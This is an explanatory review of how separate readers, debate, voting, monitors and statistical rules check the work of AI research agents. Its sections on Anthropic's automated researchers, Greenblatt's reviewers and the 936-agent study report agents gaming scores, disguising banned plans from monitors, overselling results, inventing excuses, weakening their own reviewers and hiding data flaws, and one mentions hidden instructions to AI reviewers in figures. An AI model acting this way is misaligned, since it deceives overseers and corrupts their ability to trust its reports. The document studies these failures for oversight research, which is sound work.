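In multi-agent debate, several instances answer a question, read one another's arguments and revise their answers. The procedure goes back to Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. A typical debate has four steps:

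1. Each instance answers the question on its own.
2. The software copies the answers, with their reasoning, into every instance's context and asks each instance for an updated answer.
3. The software repeats step 2 for a set number of rounds.
4. If the instances still disagree, the most common answer wins.

In one of Du and colleagues' examples, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One instance guessed 40 rubies and gave a total of 225 gems. The other calculated 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, for a total of 595 gems. After reading this, the first instance corrected its ruby count but miscounted the emeralds and answered 560. In the next round it agreed on 595.

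Debate therefore gives each instance the information that blinding would hide. If the agent that proposed a hypothesis takes part, every other instance has read its view by the second round. Only the first answers are independent, so a vote among them is the closest these experiments come to a set of blind readers.

Du and colleagues found that three ChatGPT instances were more accurate when they debated than when they took a majority vote, scoring 82 per cent against 69 on arithmetic and 85 against 81 on school mathematics. Sometimes every instance started with a wrong answer and the debate still ended with the right one, which a vote can't do. But the debates used at least twice as many model responses as the vote, so some of the gain could have come from the extra computing.

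In another kind of debate, two instances argue for opposite answers, and a judge who has not taken a side (a person or another model) decides between them.

### Debate against a simple vote

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the effect of having several answers from the effect of discussing them. Five instances of a small model answered questions from seven benchmarks. The researchers either took a vote immediately or let the instances debate first. The debates varied in which instances read each other's answers (three arrangements) and in the number of rounds (three settings).

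| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One instance | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Best of the nine debate set-ups | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

The vote scored higher than debate even though it used less compute. With Qwen, the vote's whole lead came from arithmetic, where it scored 99 per cent and the debate set-up that did best overall scored 76. The two were almost equal on the other six benchmarks. With Llama, the vote was still about 2 points ahead without arithmetic.

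*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compared debate with voting on the same budget of nine responses. Three small models debated for three rounds, and the vote was among nine independent answers. Debate beat a single model by 3 to 7 points on three of the four tasks, but it had no advantage over the vote on any of them, and on common-sense questions the vote was 2.3 points better. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found debate slightly ahead of voting on average, with many of its wins offset by losses.

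### Why debate may leave the odds unchanged

Choi and colleagues explain their result with a mathematical model. Each agent gives every possible answer a weight, and its chance of choosing an answer is that answer's share of the total. When the agent reads the others' answers, it adds 1 to an answer's weight each time that answer appears. If *a* is the weight on the right answer, *A* the total weight, *n* the number of answers the agent reads and *c* the number of those that are right, then

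new belief in the right answer = (*a* + *c*) / (*A* + *n*)

If the agents it reads are, on average, as likely to be right as it is, the expected value of *c* is *n* × *a* / *A*. The expected new belief is then *a* / *A*, the same as before.

For example, an agent with 6 of its 10 units of weight on the right answer has a belief of 60 per cent in that answer. It reads five answers, including its own, and on average three are right, which gives 9 out of 15, still 60 per cent. If all five happen to be right, its belief rises to 73 per cent, and if only one is, it falls to 47 per cent. Any single debate can raise or lower the agent's belief in the right answer, but the average stays the same, a pattern mathematicians call a martingale.

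When five independent agents vote on a yes-or-no question, the majority is right 68 per cent of the time if each agent has a 60 per cent chance of being right, but only 32 per cent of the time if each has a 40 per cent chance. Voting amplifies whichever answer the model is already more likely to give, and copies of one model will often give the same wrong answer.

The argument assumes that the agents are about equally likely to be right and that each answer counts as one unit of evidence, whatever reasoning comes with it. The second assumption is weaker, because a clear calculation of the rubies should be more persuasive than a guess. But in Choi and colleagues' experiments, the agents' average accuracy barely changed from round to round, so the theoretical model seems to describe small language models fairly well.

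More capable debaters could break the pattern. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds a term for the agent's own critique of what it has read. If that critique favours the truth on average, the expected belief in the right answer rises. The paper proposes training models to produce such critiques. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a rival theory in which Hu and colleagues prove that debate can beat a majority vote under certain conditions.

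Choi and colleagues also tried stopping agents from abandoning a right answer. Average accuracy after three rounds of debate rose from 71 to 82 per cent, but this method requires knowing the right answer in advance. A practical version, in which agents kept any answer that matched the previous majority, reached 76 per cent at best, slightly below the plain vote.

### Giving in to a wrong majority

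Debate can also make agents abandon correct answers. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) counted how often this happened and found that a prompt rewarding correctness, meant to discourage agreement for its own sake, did not reduce the number of harmful changes. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) found that agents' tendency to agree with one another could end a debate before it reached the right answer, leaving accuracy below that of a single agent. Du and colleagues had already noticed that their instances were "agreeable" and that prompting them to be more stubborn gave better final answers.

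In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), panels of judges discussed a debate before deciding. In panels without diversity, judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones, even when those with the correct answer were more confident. In diverse panels, minority judges gave up wrong answers more often than correct ones.

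Mixed teams also did better in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, overturning 64 per cent of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 43 per cent for teams of identical models. *When Debate Helps* (2026) slightly altered each copy's weights to create variety, and debate then beat voting. By contrast, *Beyond Self-Critique* (2026) describes debate among identical copies as "self-critique with theatrics".

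These results suggest that it is risky to have copies of a research agent debate what a chart shows. If most of them misread it in the same way, a copy that read it correctly may adopt their reading. A separate summarizer can also misread the chart that way, but once the software has stored a correct description, later discussion can't change it.

### Debate before a judge

The best-known evidence for debate comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), in which judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they could not read. The debaters could read the story and show the judge quotations from it, which the software checked. For comparison, judges instead heard a single adviser argue for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

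| Help for the judge | Model judge | Human judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Single adviser | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

A model judge that read the story itself scored 92.5 per cent. A separate summarizer that receives the raw data is in much the same position as that judge, so it has less need for debaters to supply evidence.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) also found, on other tasks with a text hidden from the judge, that debate helped most judges but reading the text was better. When nothing was hidden, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. On text questions with nothing hidden, Gemini 1.5 Pro became less accurate when it judged a debate between two copies of itself.

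Debate did help with an important kind of error. Kenton and colleagues found that when the stronger model had itself picked the wrong answer, judges were much better at noticing the mistake if an opponent argued against the model than if the model argued alone.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with reasons, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In three of five pairings of models, judgements were clearly better with the critic than with the proposer alone. In those three, judges with the critic accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as judges without it.

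In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's opinion without checking it. A second copy of a research agent could have the same problem if used as a critic. Elasky and colleagues also found that later rounds of argument made no measurable difference. One independent critique gave most of the benefit with less compute.

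Debate may also help people overcome their existing beliefs. Carro and colleagues asked people about unfamiliar technologies before and after they read a debate, and accuracy rose from 41 to 58 per cent. With a single adviser instead, accuracy went from 51 to 49 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream views about COVID-19 became more accurate after a debate and less accurate after hearing one adviser.

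Debate had mixed results for model judges. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 per cent, although that fall was not statistically significant.

### Checking an answer you have already seen

People who check an AI's answer can become more confident in it even when it is wrong. *Confirmation Bias: A Challenge for Scalable Oversight* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on this kind of checking.

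In the preliminary study, 192 people answered difficult questions with help from GPT-3.5, and half of them also read arguments that a model had written for both possible answers. People who read the arguments were right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for those who did not and 75 per cent for GPT-3.5 alone. The arguments may have helped a little, but neither group did better than the model it was supposed to check.

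In the main experiment, 106 people answered 48 questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question they went through these stages:

1. They estimated the probability that each of two answers was right.
2. They read GPT-4's answer, knowing that GPT-4 was right most of the time but not always. Half of them also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written.
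3. They revised their estimate.
4. They researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave a final estimate.

The group with the list was right 73 per cent of the time and the group without it 74 per cent, which is not a significant difference. Someone who accepted every GPT-4 answer would have scored 75 per cent.

Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing the research, even when the answer was wrong, although their confidence rose less in those cases. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict the answer. But finding no contradiction is good evidence only if the search would probably have found one. Experts examined the lists for the questions GPT-4 got wrong and judged only 39 per cent of the points likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

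No group did the research without first seeing GPT-4's answer, so the experiment can't show how much blinding would have helped. The researchers also did not test a debate with several rounds. Still, the groups that did the research saw an answer first, much as a research agent already has a hypothesis when it looks at the evidence.

### A critic with no responsibility

Adding more critics doesn't help much if no one has to act on what they find. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams on tasks where safety conflicted with a business goal. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both.

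Each team had a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than programs written by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less with two other Claude models.

The researchers tried having programmers review one another's work, having the manager review it, adding dedicated reviewers, and instructing the reviewers to focus on safety. None of these reliably closed the gap. The best remedy was to name one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system. Naming a safety lead without the written requirements worked well with three of the five models.

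The likely reason is that responsibility was too spread out. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program or to fix a harmful result when they found one. In a statistical analysis, differences in testing the program, finding harmful results and fixing them accounted for 84 per cent of the gap between teams and single agents. On a second task, a news recommender, the remedy mostly worked, but this explanation fitted the results less well.

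Srinivasan and colleagues studied a choice between safety and cost, not the interpretation of evidence, and they tested only Claude models. But research agents have a similar weakness, since they often identify a severe flaw in their own work and do not fix it. Another critic might only repeat the objection. An instance with the authority to block the report or change its conclusion would be more likely to help.

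### Which research errors can an opponent catch?

An opponent has its clearest advantage over a blind describer when an experiment is faulty, because judging whether a test was fair requires knowing the hypothesis. It could object, for example, that an agent had given recent data to one forecasting model but not the other. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* describes another run in which an agent took its hypothesis from a paper that already asserted it, then reached the same conclusion. When the agent reviewed its own work, it questioned a later causal step but did not check whether the whole argument merely repeated the paper's. A blind describer could not have noticed the repetition, because it would not have known about the paper.

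An opponent can also propose a new experiment. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) argues that agents should try to refute each claim, both by reanalysing existing data and by designing experiments to distinguish between explanations. A describer that does not know the explanations can't design such experiments.

An opponent has an advantage over a blind reader in catching selective reporting if it receives all the results and the draft report, because it can compare them and point out what the agent left out. An opponent can also object when the agent describes a result correctly but draws a conclusion that does not follow from it.

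*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI research system that uses a panel to debate its results. An "Optimist" looks for strong findings, a "Skeptic" challenges them and a "Methodologist" checks the methods. Another component then separates the supported claims from the unsupported ones. When the researchers removed debate from the system, the average quality score of its papers on ten topics fell from 5.62 to 4.25 out of 10. However, they also removed a debate about which hypotheses to test, so the drop doesn't show how much the criticism of results contributed.

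Debate gives no particular protection against invented numbers. AutoResearchClaw prevents these with a registry of every value its experiments produced, and software rejects a paper if its main sections contain a number that is not registered. When Liu and colleagues removed this check but kept the debates, three of the five papers that met the quality threshold contained numbers that appeared in no record. With the check in place, they found no invented numbers, whether or not the system used debate.

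The blind describer is better placed to catch a simple misreading of a chart or image, because an opponent has already read the agent's interpretation, which can sway even a judge that gathers its own evidence. Sequential unmasking could combine the two by storing the blind description before the opponent takes over.

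## What happened when other AI research systems used separate readers?

Separate readers have worked best when they could inspect the code or recompute the results, and worst when they relied on the experimenter's own account. A separate reader is any model instance, program or person that did not run the experiment. Most readers in these projects knew the hypothesis, while MAIA's summarizer does not, so the projects are only indirect evidence about it.

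### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), used agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating these steps:

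1. The agent starts a fresh session. It reads a survey of earlier research, a table of everyone's scores and a memory file of its own attempts, then chooses a training method.
2. It writes a short paper that explains the method and the reasons for trying it, without any results. The software then freezes the text.
3. One monitor reads the code and looks for banned shortcuts, such as training on the test questions. Another compares the code with the paper and rejects the method if they differ in any important way.
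4. The approved program trains the small model for about 30 minutes.
5. A separate evaluator tests the trained model and returns a score, which the agent posts with the frozen paper.

Freezing the paper works much like preregistration, because the agent can't invent a better reason for the method after seeing the score. But the sections Chen and colleagues list don't include a prediction, so the frozen text records why the agent tried the method, not which result would have counted against it.

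Unlike MAIA's summarizer, the monitors know what the agent is trying to do but don't see its results. They can read its code, and they approve or reject the method before there is a result, so a good score can't make them more lenient towards a faulty experiment.

The evaluator leaves little room for a biased reading because it applies a formula. For each benchmark (a standard set of test questions), it calculates

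share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

If a model's score rises from 0.4 to 0.7, it has closed half of the gap to a perfect score. The evaluator combines these shares across benchmarks with a geometric mean, so closing 64 per cent of the gap on one benchmark and 25 per cent on another gives 40 per cent overall. A method that fails to improve the model's score on one benchmark gets zero overall, however well it does on the others.

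A fixed rule can still miss a pattern that a person would notice. The evaluator also tests general ability, and it disqualifies a method only if the trained model's 95 per cent confidence interval on one of three tests falls entirely below the original model's. All ten reported methods passed, yet all ten lowered the score for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Each drop was small enough that it could be chance on its own, but ten drops out of ten suggest a real decline. Chen and colleagues point out the pattern and describe the check as ruling out a collapse.

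After each run, another monitor searched the agents' full records for cheating and confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4 per cent). In 26 of them, the agent had resubmitted the same model to try to score higher by chance. In 10, it had built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in 8 it had tried to disguise a banned plan from the reviewer. Some cases involved more than one of these. This monitor ran on the same model as the agents, so it may share their blind spots, and the true rate could be higher.

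Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it did so because the agent ran the same test more than once and got a lucky score. Neither the frozen paper nor the separate evaluator could prevent that kind of cheating, because the description was accurate and the score was real. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that even without cheating, the best of roughly 150 scored methods will look better than it is, so they kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. For all ten problems, the leading method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark, so the improvements were not just luck.

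This shows that the whole system worked, but not that the separate readers were responsible. In the search for a remedy for sycophancy, the main ablations removed three other parts of the system, one at a time. Without the forum where agents read one another's results, the best score fell from 23.3 to 17.1 per cent. Without the literature survey it fell from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent, and removing internet access made no detectable difference. Each condition was run only once, and the full system's two scores, 23.3 and 29.4 per cent, differ by about as much as the forum seems to contribute. These comparisons don't test the frozen papers, the monitors, the separate evaluator or the fresh sessions. The fresh sessions also weren't blind, because each agent's memory file recorded what it had tried and how it had scored.

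### Reviewers who read the agent's account

Most research doesn't produce a score that a program can check. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, has used separate model instances to review harder and less structured work. His account, *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), is based mostly on personal experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

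The reviewers helped. When Greenblatt asked a reviewer to be critical and not to trust existing descriptions of the work, it gave a reasonable picture of fairly straightforward cases. Reviewers often told an agent that it was greatly overselling its results. Starting a new agent on whatever the reviewer found missing often helped too.

Separate readers were less reliable when the agent controlled the review. Agents that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to milder criticism. MAIA's control over its summarizer creates a similar risk.

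The agents' write-ups also misled reviewers, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told the reviewer to look for the exact type of cheating the agent had used. When a reviewer pointed out unfinished work, agents made up excuses, such as time limits that did not exist, and reviewers often accepted these excuses. Runs in which agents cheated tended to achieve less but look better, so a developer who keeps whichever run gets the best review could be selecting for cheating.

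Reviewers were much more likely to miss cheating if nobody had told them to look for it. In one case, Greenblatt asked a model to merge several solutions to a problem and describe their differences. One solution involved open cheating, which made its results look much better. The model did not flag this, and Greenblatt wasted time on the merged version. When asked directly, the model immediately reported the cheating.

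In another case, agents built a set of questions that were supposed to take several steps to answer, but the questions already contained the answer to one of the steps. When Greenblatt asked to see some of the data, the model showed a neatly formatted sample without mentioning the flaw. It identified the flaw as soon as Greenblatt asked whether there were any issues. A separate summarizer's task is closer to this case, so a summarizer asked only to describe the data might leave out a flaw it could easily have found.

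Greenblatt did not count how often reviewers were right or wrong. The tasks were often near the limit of what the models could do, and Greenblatt expects fewer such problems in ordinary programming. Some other users reported less overselling from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Anthropic has since released newer models, and Greenblatt put the chance that this behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year at about 70 per cent.

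*No. 036* (Torres, 2026) describes a similar experience in a protein design competition, where a team used separate agents to coordinate, carry out and review its work. The separate reviewer helped, but it could not guarantee correct work because the agents shared assumptions.

### Reading the paper against running the code

The preprint *A Society of AI Scientists* (Ahmad, Schmidgall and 41 others, 19 November 2026) gives figures for how well different reviewers did in a study of 936 agents. Maier (2026) summarizes the results in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. Over twelve weeks, 35 human laboratories ran the agents, about two-thirds of them on Claude models. The agents wrote 936 studies, most of them experiments on small open language models, and reviewed one another's work.

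Some agents corrected themselves without a separate reader. Maier reports that 20 of the 62 agents in the first laboratory openly fixed errors in their own claims before publishing a study, making 32 corrections in total. We can't tell whether that is a good record without knowing how many wrong claims the agents left uncorrected.

Only 22.6 per cent of all the studies reported support for their main hypothesis, which is less than we would expect from agents that always confirm their own ideas. Agents received credit for negative results, which may have helped. But of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68 per cent treated this as proof that no effect existed. A small experiment can easily miss a real effect, so that conclusion usually needs more evidence.

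In the final week, one laboratory founded a journal that handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or about 4 cents each. Its ordinary referees read only the text of a paper. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. Treating the objection as evidence that a paper has a hidden flaw gives a likelihood ratio of

(11/16) / (10/16) = 1.1

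If half of all submissions have a hidden flaw, a referee's objection raises the probability that a particular paper has one from 50 to about 52 per cent. Some objections to the corrected versions were reasonable, because those versions still discussed the weakness openly. But an editor could not use the objections to tell the honest papers from the misleading ones.

Reading the code was much more informative. When the referees stopped working because the journal had run out of credit, the agent that edited it read the code of three waiting submissions. Within 15 minutes it found a serious mismatch between code and claim in each:

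- a program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key;
- a prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover;
- a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

The editor warned the other agents, and within two minutes one of them checked its own submission and found that benchmark answers had leaked into it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7 to 64.6 per cent, and the result was no longer statistically significant. The agent withdrew the paper.

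A guest editor then tested 276 referee criticisms by turning them into scripts and running the scripts on the data that came with the papers. If a referee complained that a result depended on a few extreme values, for example, a script could remove those values and repeat the analysis.

| Referee's criticism | Criticisms tested | Main conclusion overturned | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 156 | 77 | 49% |
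| Minor | 120 | 24 | 20% |

Referees could tell serious problems from small ones to some extent. Half of the criticisms they called major changed the main conclusion, compared with one in five of those they called minor. Running the scripts was the only way to find out which criticisms mattered, assuming each script tested what the referee meant.

An agent can recompute a number correctly and still misunderstand it. Agents that audited the studies recalculated main findings from the saved output files and reproduced every claim they tested, yet the journal flagged exaggerated claims in about three-quarters of its submissions. In one case, agents accurately plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service but described the pattern as a "collapse" in the models' ability to improve themselves. A blind summarizer might well have described the same collapse, unless the software had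 labeled the values as failed requests.

The study also used text-only judges to compare its agents' papers with human research, which weakens one of its best-known results. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports that the agents produced more rigorous research than humans. According to Maier, the ratings came from two Gemini models that read 202 agent papers and matched human preprints with the authors' details removed. Removing those details can reduce prejudice for or against AI, but it doesn't help judges find errors in code they can't see. The agents' overall advantage also came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured procedure for replication. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones.

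### A statistical rule in place of a reader's verdict

Another way to limit biased interpretation is to use a statistical rule to decide when the evidence is strong enough. Researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere did this in POPPER, a system they introduced in 2025 and named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that scientists should try to refute their hypotheses. Language model agents design a series of experiments and run them on existing data, and the system combines the results with a formula.

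The formula starts from the null hypothesis, which is that the claimed effect does not exist. Each experiment gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if the null hypothesis is true. POPPER converts each p-value into an e-value, a measure of evidence against the null hypothesis. One standard conversion is

*e* = 1 / (2 × √*p*)

A p-value of 0.01 gives an e-value of 5, and a p-value of 0.25 gives 1, which is no evidence either way. Larger p-values give e-values below 1 and so count against the claim. The system multiplies the e-values together and accepts the claim once

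*e*₁ × *e*₂ × … × *e*ₙ ≥ 1 / α

where α is the highest acceptable chance of accepting a false claim. If that chance is 10 per cent, the threshold is 10. Five experiments might go as follows.

| Experiment | p-value | e-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.625 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 5.0 | 7.8 |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 2.0 | 15.6 |

The product passes 10 after the fifth experiment, so the system accepts the claim and can stop. Stopping at a convenient moment normally makes a false result more likely, but this rule accounts for that. When the null hypothesis is true, each e-value averages at most 1, whatever the earlier results were, and so does the product. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the product ever reaches 1/α is then at most α.

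The rule would stop an agent from growing more confident by reading every uninformative result as slightly favourable. Valid e-values can't drift upwards like this on average, because the agent doesn't choose them and an overestimate in one experiment can't enter the calculation.

But the agent does choose the analysis that produces the p-value. Suppose it tries ten independent analyses of an effect that does not exist and passes on only the smallest p-value. The resulting e-value averages about 2.8 instead of 1, and the guarantee no longer holds. The agent can also test something only loosely related to the claim. For example, a tiny p-value for the relation between owning a yacht and living longer is not evidence that sailing is healthy, since rich people live longer anyway. A reader who knows the hypothesis still has to check that each experiment is relevant to it.

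### People as the separate reader

Developers often assume that a human expert will catch any mistakes an agent makes. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (October 2026), Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested how independent experts are when they work with an agent. They asked 50 specialists in causal inference (estimating what effect something had) to analyse data with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The data came from a fictional farming cooperative that had offered its members an advice service, and the specialists had to recommend whether to expand or end the service.

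Each specialist had to make four decisions about the analysis, each with two defensible options. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) gives the example of whether to measure success by crop yield per hectare or by yield relative to operating costs. For each decision, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The specialists did not know this. The agent had instructions to argue honestly and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted its position.

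The specialists chose the agent's option in 86 per cent of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. They therefore chose a given option about 72 percentage points more often when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. Better judgement on the agent's part can't explain this, because a coin flip had determined which option the agent favoured.

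The direct effect on the final recommendation was less clear, at 17 percentage points (p = 0.069). But the agent may have influenced it through the earlier decisions. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's randomly assigned positions on the four analytical decisions correctly predicted 82 per cent of the final recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common one.

When Herdağdelen and colleagues asked the specialists to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. An outsider who saw a human expert's signature would therefore have learned little about who had made the decisions.

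Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake. The agent may have improved the work. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), 55 per cent of analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6 per cent of those done with it. The trial was fairly small, and KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started.

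The researchers suggest that agents could present the best arguments for both options, or ask for the person's view first. Asking first may not be enough, because specialists who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent disagreed with them than when it agreed. But if the software stored their first view, a later reader could at least see that they had switched.

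Expertise may help people catch bad work more than it helps them resist a persuasive argument for a reasonable option. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals did the same data science task with an agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the task but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's output, but they completed less of the task.

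Such checking takes time that people may not have. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes agents that produced more notes, proofs and code within weeks than its authors could review in months. It also cites a survey of 637 scientists, in which 46 per cent of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output.

### What each reader sees

The readers in these projects received very different material. The table compares them with MAIA's summarizer.

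| Reader | What it receives | What it can't see | Knows the hypothesis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAIA's summarizer | Images | Activation values and earlier experiments | Not directly |
| Anthropic's monitors | Frozen paper and code | Results of the method | Yes |
| Anthropic's evaluator | Trained model | The agent's reasons for the method | Not needed |
| Greenblatt's reviewers | The work and the agent's write-ups | Varies | Usually |
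| Text-only referees | Finished paper | Code and data | Yes |
| POPPER's rule | p-values | Analyses the agent left out | Not needed |
| Human analysts | Raw data and the agent's advice | That a coin chose the agent's position | Yes |

The agent's prose was the material most likely to mislead readers. It misled Greenblatt's reviewers, and it gave the journal's referees too little information to tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one. In the human trial, specialists adopted the agent's arguments even when they had access to the raw data. Code showed what the agent had done, which sometimes contradicted what it had written. This made code more useful than prose, although a reader who sees the code can rarely be kept blind.

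Raw results are the best material for a blind reader, as long as it also learns about technical faults, such as the failed requests that looked like a collapse. Even charts carry some risk. Torres mentions cases where authors hid instructions to AI reviewers inside published figures.

These projects compared readers that differed in what they could inspect, what they could run or which opinion they were given. None gave the same results to two otherwise identical readers, only one of which was told the hypothesis. At about 4 cents a review, the price at the agents' journal, running that test with 1,000 readings of each kind would cost about $75 in total, although long data files would raise the cost.
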